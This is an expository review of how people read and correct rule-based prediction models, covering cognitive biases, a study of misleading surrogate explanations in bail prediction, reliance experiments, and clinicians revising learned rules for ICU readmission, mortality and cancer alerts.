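People can understand a rule without believing it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three qualities that are often lumped together as "interpretable". A rule is comprehensible if people can apply it correctly to new cases, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they accept it. The rule "The temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days" is easy to apply, but nobody who knows anything about weather would believe it.

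A rule can have all three qualities and still be wrong, so people can accept a faulty rule because it sounds sensible. They can also reject a rule that is right about the data because it seems absurd, as the asthma rule does.

### Which rules do people find plausible?

Most rule learners favor short rules, and designers often assume that readers do too. Fürnkranz and his coauthors tested that assumption in five experiments with 390 online workers from the United States, Britain and Canada. In the first experiment, workers chose the more plausible rule in each pair they saw. The rules concerned traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms, topics that people can understand but whose rules they could not check from memory. The two rules in a pair usually differed in length but were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases.

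The workers preferred longer rules on two of the four topics and showed no clear preference on the other two. The correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for traffic and films. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it may partly reflect those particular rules.

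An example from the mushroom data suggests why long rules can be persuasive. One rule identifies poisonous mushrooms by their foul odor alone and covers 2,160 of them. Another has five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, and covers 2,192. The longer rule looks more like the work of someone who knows mushrooms, but neither rule makes a mistake in the data.

People may prefer long rules partly because they misunderstand the word "and". In the second experiment, the researchers added screening questions that people could answer only if they knew that "and" requires a case to meet every condition. Many more people failed the screening (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms). Among those who passed, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. The harder screening probably removed careless readers too, so misunderstanding "and" may not fully explain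 the change for cities.

A further experiment suggests that one convincing condition can make a whole rule seem convincing. Other workers rated how strongly each condition pointed to the outcome. For rules about cities, people tended to prefer the rule that contained the single most relevant condition (a correlation of 0.31). A clinician who sees "urea is high" might likewise accept the rule without looking closely at its other conditions.

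The researchers deliberately chose topics in which these workers were not experts. But Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred a model that listed the evidence for and against from every feature. That preference is a problem for methods such as TURS, which add a condition only if it improves the model enough to justify including it. Clinicians may distrust a short rule for leaving out things they would normally consider, even if those things would not improve the prediction.

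### Mistakes in reading a rule's numbers

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty biases that could affect how people read rules. It takes most of them from general psychology and calls for testing them on rules. The example of the invented hospital illustrates three of them.

The best known is the conjunction fallacy. Psychologists describe Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In the original study, 85% of people chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Applied to rules, the mistake is to think that a more detailed description fits more people. At the hospital, 60 patients had high urea and came back, but only 24 of them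 were 75 or older.

The rate can still rise when the number falls. It is 30% for everyone with high urea and 48% for those who are also 75 or older, so a reader who expects the longer rule to show a higher risk is not committing the fallacy. Misreading "and" is more damaging here. In one experiment, about a quarter of people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Someone who read the hospital's rule that way would apply the 48% rate to 450 patients instead of 50.

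A second mistake is to confuse a rule with its converse. Of the patients with high urea, 30% were readmitted, while 68% of all readmitted patients (60 of 88) had high urea. A doctor who remembers that most readmitted patients had high urea could easily think the printed 30% is too low and wrongly raise it.

The third is to look at how accurate a rule is and ignore how many cases it covers. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this directly with rules about films. One rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 55% for the first rule and from about 40% to 65% for the second, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the second rule is more accurate. When workers could see such figures, they tended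 to prefer the more accurate rule in a pair (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films a rule covered had no detectable effect on their preference.

Kliegr and colleagues recommend printing counts instead of percentages, because people make fewer mistakes with counts in other tasks. The film experiment casts some doubt on that remedy, because its display already gave the counts in plain sentences next to the percentages and people still ignored coverage. Printing the confidence interval, which the review also suggests, might work better because the reader doesn't have to know what a small number implies.

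Rule learners tend to overrate rules that are very accurate on a handful of cases, and the Pittsburgh program used a scoring formula to guard against this. If people have the same weakness, as Kliegr and colleagues warn, asking experts to improve a learned model may not correct it. An expert who chooses between rules by their printed risks could undo the formula's effect.

Overlapping rules may also win undeserved trust through repetition, because people believe a statement more after seeing it several times. Ten rules that all include "urea is high" may look like ten separate findings, although they could rest on the same 60 readmissions. Interpretable Decision Sets penalizes overlap between rules for the same class, and limiting this effect is a better reason to do so than saving reading time. However, the evidence for the effect comes from general statements rather than rules.

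Clinicians may do better than these studies suggest when their decisions have real consequences. In one experiment in the review, paying people for correct answers cut the rate of the conjunction fallacy from 58% to 33%, though that means a third of people still made the mistake.

### Rules that describe another model

Rules can also mislead when they only imitate the model. Many programs explain a black box, a model too complex to read, by learning rules that approximate its predictions. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed how easily such rules can lead people to approve a model they would otherwise reject.

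The researchers recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which facts about a defendant a model should and should not use to predict who would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail time and failures to appear.

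They also generated three sets of rules that imitated this model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
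| First imitation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second imitation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third imitation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too wide to dismiss. The students' written reasons also centered on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did not help much.

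The black box in this experiment was a set of readable rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani built it that way so that one group could see how it worked, and nearly everyone in that group rejected it. The result is a good argument for models that consist of rules, because if the printed rules make the predictions, nobody can leave race out of the printout while the model still uses it.

A rule set with a hidden order falls somewhat short of this. The bail model also had a hidden order, because it used the rules' accuracy to resolve conflicts between them.

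### A harmless variable can stand in for another

Suppose a court used the third imitation as its actual model. The printed rules would then describe the court's model exactly, and 88% of the students might approve of them. But the court's predictions would match the rejected model's for 98% of defendants.

Lakkaraju and Bastani explain this by correlation. If postcode is closely related to race, rules about postcodes can reproduce the effect of rules about race. They prove that if an acceptable variable always has the same value as a forbidden one, an imitation can match the model perfectly without mentioning the forbidden one. In the bail data, it may instead be that race and gender changed few predictions to begin with, and an agreement of 98% is consistent with either explanation.

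Even a model made entirely of readable rules can win undeserved trust, because experts can't tell from the rules alone which patient traits they indirectly reflect. A hospital's rule about missed appointments might partly pick out patients who cannot afford the bus fare, but its wording would not show that. To find out, the hospital would have to compare predictions and mistakes between groups of patients, using information that the model may not contain. If the hospital deleted race or income from its records, the rules would look better, but it could no longer compare patients on those traits.

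### Do rules help people reject bad advice?

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two experiments tested whether rules help people do this. Both used Anchors, a program that explains one prediction at a time. It looks for a few facts about the case that nearly always lead the model to the same prediction.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues recruited 300 online workers to predict either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Some worked alone, some received a model's prediction, and some received the prediction with a rule. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. Receiving predictions improved accuracy on the income task, but adding the rule made no significant difference on either task.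 People followed correct predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, and the rule did not change that. Of the 200 people who received predictions, 14 were more accurate than the model, and ten of those 14 had not seen any rules.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared rules with other explanations. Their 288 online participants decided whether to approve loans. One group worked alone and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups also saw an explanation:

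- a rule from Anchors
- a chart of how much each feature counted
- three similar applications
- three changed versions of the application that would reverse the prediction (counterfactuals)

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy at the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest, although people found them harder to understand than the charts. Twelve people called the rules useful and easy to understand, while another 12 complained that they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning.

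The model was wrong about three of the eight applications in the main test. Of all the people who received advice, between 72% and 85% agreed with it on each of those three. On average across the applications, people followed wrong advice 77% of the time and correct advice 69% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately picked more mistakes than the model usually makes, and the model was highly confident in two of the three. Participants also saw the advice before deciding, so some of those who agreed with a wrong prediction would have made the same mistake alone. The published figures for wrong advice do not separate people who saw rules from those who did not.

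The way the rules were displayed may have encouraged misplaced trust. Cau and Spano required each rule to have a precision of at least 95% and printed its precision beside it. Precision here means how often the model makes the same prediction when the rule's conditions hold, whether or not that prediction is right. A wrong prediction could therefore come with a rule marked 95% or more, and someone new to the subject could easily mistake that figure for the chance that the advice was correct.

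In both experiments, the participants were lay people and the rules described a different model. A clinician reviewing a rule-based model has a more promising task, because finding one faulty rule can prevent many wrong predictions, while these participants had to catch each wrong prediction separately. Still, the results are evidence against the common hope that people will check advice more carefully simply because a rule appears beside it.

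### When the expert is wrong

Experts can also distrust a sound rule. For many years, most doctors avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure, because the drugs weaken the heart's contractions. Large trials in the 1990s showed that beta-blockers reduce deaths in many of these patients. If a program had learned from earlier records that heart failure patients on beta-blockers were less likely to die, a cardiologist would probably have deleted the rule.

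The cardiologist would also have had a good reason. Doctors might have given the drugs only to their healthier patients, which would produce the same pattern even if the drugs were harmful. The trials settled the question because they assigned the drugs at random. Hospital records alone could not have settled it, no matter how readable the rules were.

An expert's existing beliefs affect which evidence they look for. In an experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. People who suspected "add two each time" tended to try sequences that fit, such as 3, 5, 7. They seldom tried one that would prove them wrong, so they missed the actual rule, which was any three ascending numbers. Clinicians may similarly think of patients who confirm their opinion of a learned rule, whether they like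 it or think it absurd.

Kliegr and colleagues describe some remedies that take fairly little effort. In one study, instructions to consider evidence on both sides cut the share of people who argued one-sidedly from 50% to 27.5%. In another, taking notes before the final judgment helped. Clinicians who see a rule's risk figure first can too easily find a reason why it makes sense, so a hospital could also ask them what risk they expect for a group before showing them the figure, much as *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* hid the death rates from its 15 clinicians.

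### How to tell a faulty rule from a discovery

Suppose the invented hospital's program learns a rule that patients who live alone have a 3% risk of readmission, based on 6 readmissions among 200 such patients. The average risk is 8.8%, and the doctors expected people who live alone to do worse. The rule could be a discovery, but several more ordinary explanations would produce the same figure.

| Possible explanation | How to check | What to do if it is correct |
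|---|---|---|
| Other rules have already removed the high-risk patients | Calculate the rate for everyone who lives alone | Keep the rule and print its full condition |
| Chance | Test the rule on new patients | Delete it |
| Staff record "lives alone" only for some patients | Compare the records with a sample of patients' actual circumstances | Repair the data and learn again |
| Patients died at home or went to another hospital | Look up deaths and admissions elsewhere | Correct the outcomes and learn again |
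| The hospital sends a nurse to people who live alone | Compare patients who did and did not get visits | Use the rule to plan beds, but not to decide who needs a nurse |

Chance is a less likely explanation here than it was for the small film rule, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%. But a program that tries many conditions will find some that look predictive by luck. If it tested 1,000 conditions that had nothing to do with readmission, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test of significance. The interval printed beside a rule is not adjusted for this search, so the rule needs to be tested on patients whose data the program has not used.

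Data on new patients from the same hospital can rule out chance but not the last three explanations. Data from a hospital with different practices is more useful for testing those. If the low risk disappears at a hospital that doesn't send nurses to visit patients, the visits become the leading explanation, although the two hospitals may differ in other ways.

A doctor's explanation for a surprising rule is a reason to run one of these checks but cannot replace it, because clinicians can think of a mechanism for almost any pattern. For example, they could easily have explained a high risk among people who live alone.

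If the rule passes all the checks, the doctors should keep it even if they dislike it, but they should be careful about what they conclude from it. Perhaps frail people tend to move in with relatives or into care homes, so those who still live alone are fitter than average. The rule would then be good for predicting who will come back, but a bad reason to advise anyone to live alone. The hospital should check this explanation too, and could start by comparing how many patients in each group can walk and dress without help.

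## Where have clinicians corrected rules learned from patient data?

Clinicians have corrected learned rules in several studies of intensive care and cancer. The studies were small and used records of past patients, and none of the main ones reports using a corrected model to treat patients. They still show what experts object to in real rules and how hard it is to tell whether a correction improved the model.

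### Five rules about leaving intensive care

Yang's pilot at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands is the most direct test of correcting a truly unordered rule set. The model predicts whether a patient who moves from intensive care to an ordinary ward will need intensive care again within seven days. Intensive care beds are scarce, but moving a patient out too early is dangerous. In the Leiden data, about 20% of the patients who returned to intensive care died within 30 days, compared with 4% of the others.

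About 7% of the 12,172 patients came back within that time. The thesis dates the records to 2020, but a later article by Yang and colleagues, with the same patient counts, says they run from January 2011 to January 2020. The model has five rules and a default:

| Condition | Risk | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 |
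| Longest clotting time at least 43.1 seconds, and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% | 548 |
| Average white-cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.8 | 16.2% | 464 |
| At least six potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and no heart or chest surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 |
| At least two platelet counts in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and heart or chest surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 |
| None of these | 5.9% | 3,220 |

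On the test patients, the five-rule model had an ROC-AUC of 0.705. CART, a standard program for learning decision trees, scored 0.690 with 25 rules, and CN2 scored 0.641 with 851. The five-rule model's lead over CART is small compared with the uncertainty in its score, for which the later article gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.666 to 0.746. The article also reports 0.752 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is too complex to read, so a hospital would give up some accuracy by choosing the five rules, which fit on half a page.

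Only one expert reviewed the rules, and that expert objected to the platelet and white-cell rules. Yang replaced each rule separately by learning a new one without the variable the expert disliked.

| | Platelet rule | White-cell rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 3,922 patients at 1.9% | 464 patients at 16.2% |
| Replacement | At least two white-cell counts, other conditions unchanged: 3,958 patients at 1.9% | No C-reactive protein (CRP) result in the last 24 hours: 839 patients at 3.0% |
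| ROC-AUC | 0.705 → 0.706 | 0.705 → 0.704 |
| PR-AUC | 0.164 → 0.164 | 0.164 → 0.172 |

Yang did not report a model with both replacements.

### Why an unchanged score says little about the edits

Yang concludes that the program can drop variables that doctors consider irrelevant without losing predictive performance. The scores support this conclusion, but they don't show that either edit was good.

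In the platelet case, the ROC-AUC stayed the same because the model barely changed. Laboratories usually count platelets and white cells in the same blood test, so a patient with two platelet counts nearly always has two white cell counts. The two rules cover almost the same number of patients and assign them the same risk. Replacing a bad rule with any near-copy would leave the ROC-AUC almost unchanged.

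The expert's reason is also hard to generalize. The fourth rule counts potassium tests, which seems to reflect staff behavior as much as counting platelet tests does, but the expert kept that rule. Perhaps six potassium tests in a day suggested that staff were worried about the patient, while two platelet counts did not. Yang's feedback format recorded which variable the expert disliked but had no place for the reason.

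The white-cell case is more serious because the old rule identified patients who were more likely to come back, while the CRP rule that replaced it identifies patients who were less likely to. The ROC-AUC can stay level after such a swap because both kinds of rule can raise it equally. Based on the printed figures, the white-cell rule covers about 11% of the training patients who came back and 4% of those who did not, while the CRP rule covers about 4% and 9%. For a single yes-or-no rule, the ROC-AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two percentages, or about 0.53 for each rule.

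The two rules aren't equally useful to a doctor deciding whether someone can leave. The original model gives a 16.2% risk to a patient who has a very high white-cell count and meets none of the other rules. After the edit, that patient falls under the default. Even if all 464 patients moved into the default and all 839 patients covered by the new rule moved out of it, the default risk would rise only to about 8%. The edit would therefore roughly halve the predicted risk for someone who may have an infection.

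PR-AUC, which gives more weight to finding the rare patients who come back, rose slightly after this edit. That could mean the white-cell warning was less reliable on new patients than its 16.2% suggests. But if white-cell counts were similar in the test data, only about 19 of the test patients who came back would have met the rule, too few to be sure.

Doctors probably skip the CRP test when a patient looks well, so a rule that relies on a missing CRP result partly relies on their judgment. If the hospital began testing everyone before discharge, the rule would apply to nobody. If doctors instead skipped more tests to save money, it would apply to sicker patients but still predict 3.0%. Neither problem would show up in the rule's scores on the test data, because the same testing habits shaped that data.

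The expert may not have wanted to ban white-cell counts. Yang reports only that the expert disliked the rule, "which contains only one literal" (one condition). The expert may have thought that a single blood value was too little evidence for such a high risk, much as the medical experts in Kononenko's study rejected short rules. In that case, it would have been better to keep the white-cell count and look for a second condition, but the program could treat the objection only as a complaint about the variable.

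The pilot also did not measure trust. The chapter's abstract says that removing irrelevant conditions increases physicians' trust, but its discussion says that only a user study could show whether trust has increased. The later article says that nobody has done such a study and that one is needed before the hospital uses the model.

### The rejected rules came back

When Yang and colleagues published the model in a medical informatics journal in October 2025, they printed the original five rules, including the two the expert had disliked. They added a clinical explanation to each rule, for example that a high white-cell count may indicate severe inflammation or infection. Yang does not name the expert from the pilot, so that person may have changed their mind, or other doctors may have disagreed with them.

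The article explains the platelet rule in two contradictory ways. A note beside the rule says that frequent platelet counts may reflect routine monitoring of stable patients after surgery, but the main text describes these patients as having few platelet measurements. The rule itself requires at least two in the first 24 hours. Both explanations make a low risk sound natural, which shows how easily a reader can find a plausible but wrong reason for a condition.

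By August 2026, the team's main example of what the model could do was the white-cell rule, which was removed in the pilot with almost no change in ROC-AUC. ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) reports that patients whose white-cell count rises substantially in the last 24 hours are more than three times as likely to return as the average patient. Siri van der Meijden, one of the researchers, says such a warning could help doctors find and treat an infection earlier.

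But the article's description doesn't match the published rule, even though the rule is short and readable. The rule requires a high average count, not a rise, and 16.2% is a little over twice the average risk. Only the rule about urea and breathing rate gives more than three times the average. A doctor who relied on the article would be alarmed by a count that rose from 6 to 15, which the rule ignores, and might be reassured by one that stayed at 25, which the rule flags.

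ICT&health reports that doctors do not yet use the Leiden model in practice. According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, three Dutch hospitals already use another model, Pacmed Critical, for the same decision, and each hospital's version is trained on its own records because such models often perform poorly at other hospitals. The Leiden rules would need the same caution, because a threshold of six potassium tests depends on how often Leiden's staff order them.

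### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* collected opinions from 15 clinicians without showing them the patients' outcomes. The data covered 24,508 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each of 126 RuleFit rules, clinicians compared the typical values and ranges of patients who met the rule with those of all patients. They then rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale from greatly reduced to greatly increased. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule, and were each paid $100.

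The researchers then investigated the rules where the clinicians' ranking differed most from the actual death rates, and two of these differences led them to problems in the data.

In one case, a coding fault gave patients with a breathing tube the lowest possible coma score. Clinicians expected patients with very low scores to be in great danger, but the group included both people in a deep coma and people who only had a tube, and the latter died less often.

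The other problem concerned the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio normally means that the lungs are working well, so clinicians expected a low risk, but the data showed a higher one. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Some of the learned rules had limits just above that number, such as 336.67. Such a rule appears to select patients with healthy lungs, but it also excludes everyone without a measurement. About 60% of the patients with a measurement had a breathing tube, and those patients were more likely to die.

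| Group | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Coma score below 8, no breathing tube | 28% |
| Breathing tube | 19% |
| Oxygen ratio above 336.67, no breathing tube | 4.6% |
| Oxygen ratio above 336.67, breathing tube | 13% |

The clinicians correctly judged what a high oxygen ratio means for the body, but the rule also accurately described the patients in the database. Whether a patient had a breathing tube explained the difference. That variable was not among the 17 the model could use, so the researchers had to recover it from a later release of the data.

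The filled-in values may have misled the clinicians too. Five of the six rules whose risk they overestimated most showed 332.6 as the typical oxygen ratio. In those groups, the typical value was probably the average that the researchers had inserted, and nothing on the screen indicated this.

Other gaps seem to have been the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients whose other measurements were fairly good, and underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble. The researchers suggest that doctors may need more training on these points.

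This creates a difficulty for the next step, because the method weakens a rule whenever clinicians and data disagree, whoever is right. The general version sets the penalty on each rule as follows:

penalty = strength × (gap between the two rankings ÷ spread of the clinicians' answers)

For the same gap, the formula penalizes a rule less when the clinicians disagree about it, which is sensible because a divided panel is weaker evidence. But if all 15 share the same mistaken belief about old age, their answers vary little and a rule that contradicts the belief gets a large penalty. The formula works well only if shared beliefs are right more often than the patterns they contradict.

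In this study, dropping the rules that clinicians disputed most raised accuracy on the recoded records and on later patients, which suggests the clinicians were right, at least for these two groups. Models restricted to rules that clinicians largely agreed with also needed fewer training patients to reach their best performance on the recoded records, about 400 compared with about 800 for models that could use all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on the recoded records.

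The "strength" in the formula sets how much the clinicians' advice counts. Teams usually choose such settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The researchers point out that, with enough data from the same source, cross-validation would set the strength to zero. The model would then ignore the clinicians completely, even where their advice would have protected it from a coding fault. This is a more general version of the problem with the Leiden scores. The researchers propose choosing the strength on separate data, ideally from another institution.

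They did not have such data, and the study did not affect anyone's care. A follow-up, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025), has a design that could answer the question better. It used the method to predict when children could safely come off a breathing machine, and tested it in a second intensive care unit as well as the one that supplied the training data.

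Another team used clinicians' judgments to choose among rules for an alarm. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* started with 3,198 rules about four vital signs, cut them to 389 with a statistical method, and then used both clinicians' ratings and the rules' performance to select among these before retraining. Rating 389 rules at 20 seconds each would take a clinician more than two hours.

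### Experts who rewrite a rule instead of rejecting it

In the Leiden and Boston studies, clinicians could object to a rule but not rewrite it. Witschel, Laurenzi and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Warning System that combines Machine Learning and a Rule-Based Approach*, gave experts more freedom. Their planned system would tell cancer patients at home when to contact a doctor. The data came from a phone app in which 266 patients, most with breast cancer, had made 16,670 daily entries about symptoms, medicines and well-being. For each entry, the program tried to predict whether the patient would make an unplanned visit to a doctor or hospital that day or in the next three days. Only 166 entries, or 1%, had such a visit in that period.

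A medical expert first wrote some rules by hand after looking at examples of unplanned visits. None of these rules matched any of the 166 entries. This may be because useful rules are hard to invent, or because the expert described genuine emergencies that happened not to lead to a visit.

The learned rules found 47 of the 166 entries and raised 263 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven was correct. The researchers weighted a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which their medical experts thought reasonable. The rules received 1,453 penalty points, compared with 1,660 for never raising an alarm. Even this modest gain may be overstated, because one visit can produce four nearly identical entries. If the researchers split the entries at random, some entries from the same visit would have landed in both the training and test data.

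Two medical experts then discussed the 12 best rules. They accepted three unchanged, rejected three and changed six. A list of banned variables could not express two of those changes.

- One rule predicted a visit if the diagnosis mentioned a "clip marker" and well-being fell below 75 out of 100. The experts explained that doctors use the clip to mark a breast tumor that chemotherapy is shrinking before surgery, and that feeling somewhat worse is normal during that treatment. They wanted a warning only if well-being had been falling for several days and the patient also had nausea or fatigue.
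- Another rule covered patients who took a particular cancer drug, had cancer in their lymph vessels and rated their well-being below 47. The experts recognized this as end-of-life care. They kept the condition but changed the response, so that the alert would ask the home care service to do more to relieve the patient's suffering instead of sending the patient to a doctor.

In four of the six changed rules, the experts kept the condition and changed the action that follows. The program had identified patients who needed help, but its rules treated a visit as the help they needed. Comparing predicted visits with actual visits would not reveal this mistake, and choosing different variables would not correct it.

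In the first example, the experts wanted to know whether well-being was falling, but the program had only each day's value. Testing the improved rule would first require a new variable. Witschel and colleagues describe this as work in progress. They report no results for the edited rules, and no patient had received a warning based on those rules.

An older example from breast cancer diagnosis had the same limit. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) reviews studies from 2001 and 2012 that compared learned rules with a radiologist's. One learned rule linked the density and volume of calcium deposits to cancer. It was statistically significant, but the radiologist considered it risky without more evidence, and the radiologist's own version also required an irregular shape. The researchers then tested the radiologist's rules on 30 cases. The rules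 agreed with the radiologist's diagnosis in 18. The other 12 depended on features outside the 11 that the researchers had recorded, so the radiologist could not add them to the rules.

### Rules about what happens first

Intensive care doctors also revised rules in *Reinforcement Logic Rule Learning for Temporal Point Processes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a different group. These rules can include the order of events, such as "low sodium, then low chloride, then high urea". The researchers used records of 2,023 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the later release of the Boston hospital's data. They looked for patterns that come before either very low urine output, a sign of failing circulation, or a return to normal output.

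The rules have weights that add up, so none outranks another:

rate of the event = exp(starting value + sum of (rule weight × number of times its pattern has occurred))

One of the strongest rules combines low sodium, low chloride and low resistance in the blood vessels. It has a weight of 0.82, so one occurrence makes low urine output about 2.3 times as likely in the next moment.

The doctors checked the rules and edited some that were only partly consistent with the disease. They considered all 18 rules on the final list, original and edited, clinically meaningful. That judgment is about a rule's content, and a rule with meaningful content can still have little effect on the prediction. The first rule combines low blood pressure, high urea and acidic blood, which any intensive care doctor would take seriously, but its weight is 0.0015, so one occurrence raises the predicted rate by less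 than 0.2%. A doctor who approved the wording could easily believe that the model rates these patients as high-risk.

To test the edits, the researchers fitted the weights once with the original rules and once with the revised ones, and the revised rules fitted the records better. This is the only study here in which experts measurably improved a model by changing the wording of its rules. However, the comparison measures only how closely the model fits the data during training, not how well it works on new patients, and it doesn't show which edits helped. The paper also doesn't report how many doctors took part. The researchers used only past records, and some of their rules concern drugs, so a doctor could mistake a rule about what came before recovery for advice about what to give.

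### Telling the program what to look for

An expert can also guide the program before it learns any rules. In *GuideR* (Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś, 2018), the user lists rules that must appear, conditions or variables to prefer, and others to avoid. The program builds the rest of the model around these requirements. When several rules apply, it combines their predictions by voting or averaging, without ranking the rules.

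The medical example used records of 187 children who received stem cell transplants from unrelated donors. Each rule predicts a survival curve, which shows what share of a group is still alive over time. The researchers wanted to examine whether a higher dose of a certain type of stem cell helps children live longer. They tried four sets of requirements for the rules. One required every rule to include the dose, and another allowed only two rules, which divided the children at a dose of 10 million cells per kilogram.

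The automatic rules had a prediction error of 0.212, and the four guided versions had errors between 0.221 and 0.235. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 187 children are too few to show that the versions are equally good. The guided rules also divided the children into quite different groups from the automatic ones. As at Leiden, very different models had similar scores, so a doctor could not use the scores to choose which one to believe.

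*GuideR* also has two examples from coal mines, where more data were available. Two simple rules based on expert knowledge were significantly worse at predicting dangerous tremors than the rules the program learned automatically. When the program was set to prefer the same variable but could find the other conditions itself, it matched the accuracy of the automatic rules with 39 rules instead of 67. In the methane example, requiring some rules to consider whether the cutting machine was running reduced the error in predicted methane levels by about 12%, but requiring three particular variables in every rule gave worse results than simply predicting the average. Expert knowledge helped most when it guided the choice of variables and the program worked out the exact conditions from the data.

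The paper does not describe a doctor using the program, and the researchers did not try the transplant rules in patient care. But one of their requirements is a good example of a correction that a clinician should insist on. The automatic rules used how long a child's platelets took to recover and whether the disease had returned. Nobody knows either fact on the day of the transplant, and a child has to survive long enough for the platelets to recover. In one guided version, the researchers banned recovery times. Its error of 0.235 was the highest of the five, but doctors choosing a dose could not have used the recovery times anyway.

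## What happens in experiments where users edit the rules?

In the clinical studies, a few experts corrected rules, but nobody tested whether this helped them understand the model. Some newer experiments do test this, and also measure how the edits affect the model's accuracy. However, most of their participants are students, and two of the projects replaced the user with a simulation or with rules that the researcher supplied.

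### Turning a network into a tree and back

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a program that displays a neural network as a decision tree and lets people edit the tree. The edited tree becomes the starting point for a new network, so edits change the predictions as well as the explanation.

To make the tree, the program records the network's predictions for many cases and trains a small tree to reproduce them. In the study, the trees gave the same predictions as the networks in about 97% of cases.

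To go the other way, the program turns each part of the tree into neurons. Each test, such as "age is 75 or more", becomes two neurons, one for true and one for false. Further neurons join the tests with simple arithmetic, where *p* and *q* are 1 for true and 0 for false:

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)
p OR q = min(1, p + q)

If a patient has high urea and is 75 or older, the first formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of these is true, it gives 0. The second formula joins different paths through the tree that lead to the same prediction.

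This conversion is exact when each test is strictly true or false. But training requires gradual tests, so the program smooths them, and a patient just under an age limit then partly meets the condition, as with FURIA's fuzzy rules. The program also adds spare neurons with weights of zero, which do nothing at first but can learn patterns during training that the user's tree leaves out.

Users can ask for two kinds of help. In one, the program adjusts only the thresholds, and users can lock any they want to keep. In the other, it retrains the whole network and may add, remove or rearrange tests. To stop the new tree from drifting too far from the user's, it minimizes a total of three terms:

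loss = errors on the data
 + a × disagreement with the predictions of the user's tree
 + b × number of edits separating the two trees

Users set *a* and *b* with sliders, then accept all or part of the result.

### Forty-three students predict a model

The main study had 43 students from 18 fields. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 edited it by hand and 14 edited it with the program's help. The three tasks, each with four or five features, were to predict whether someone has a high income, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease.

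The researchers deliberately created a conflict between the students' knowledge and the network. They split the income and heart data by gender, and the housing data by whether the house was more than 50 years old. They then trained the network on one part and gave the students a guideline tree learned from the other.

For each task, the students predicted the model's answers to 20 cases, first without the tree and then with it.

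| Correct predictions, tree hidden → visible | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

The two editing groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both did significantly better than the readers. Chen and colleagues attribute this advantage to the generation effect, a finding from psychology that people learn material better when they produce it themselves.

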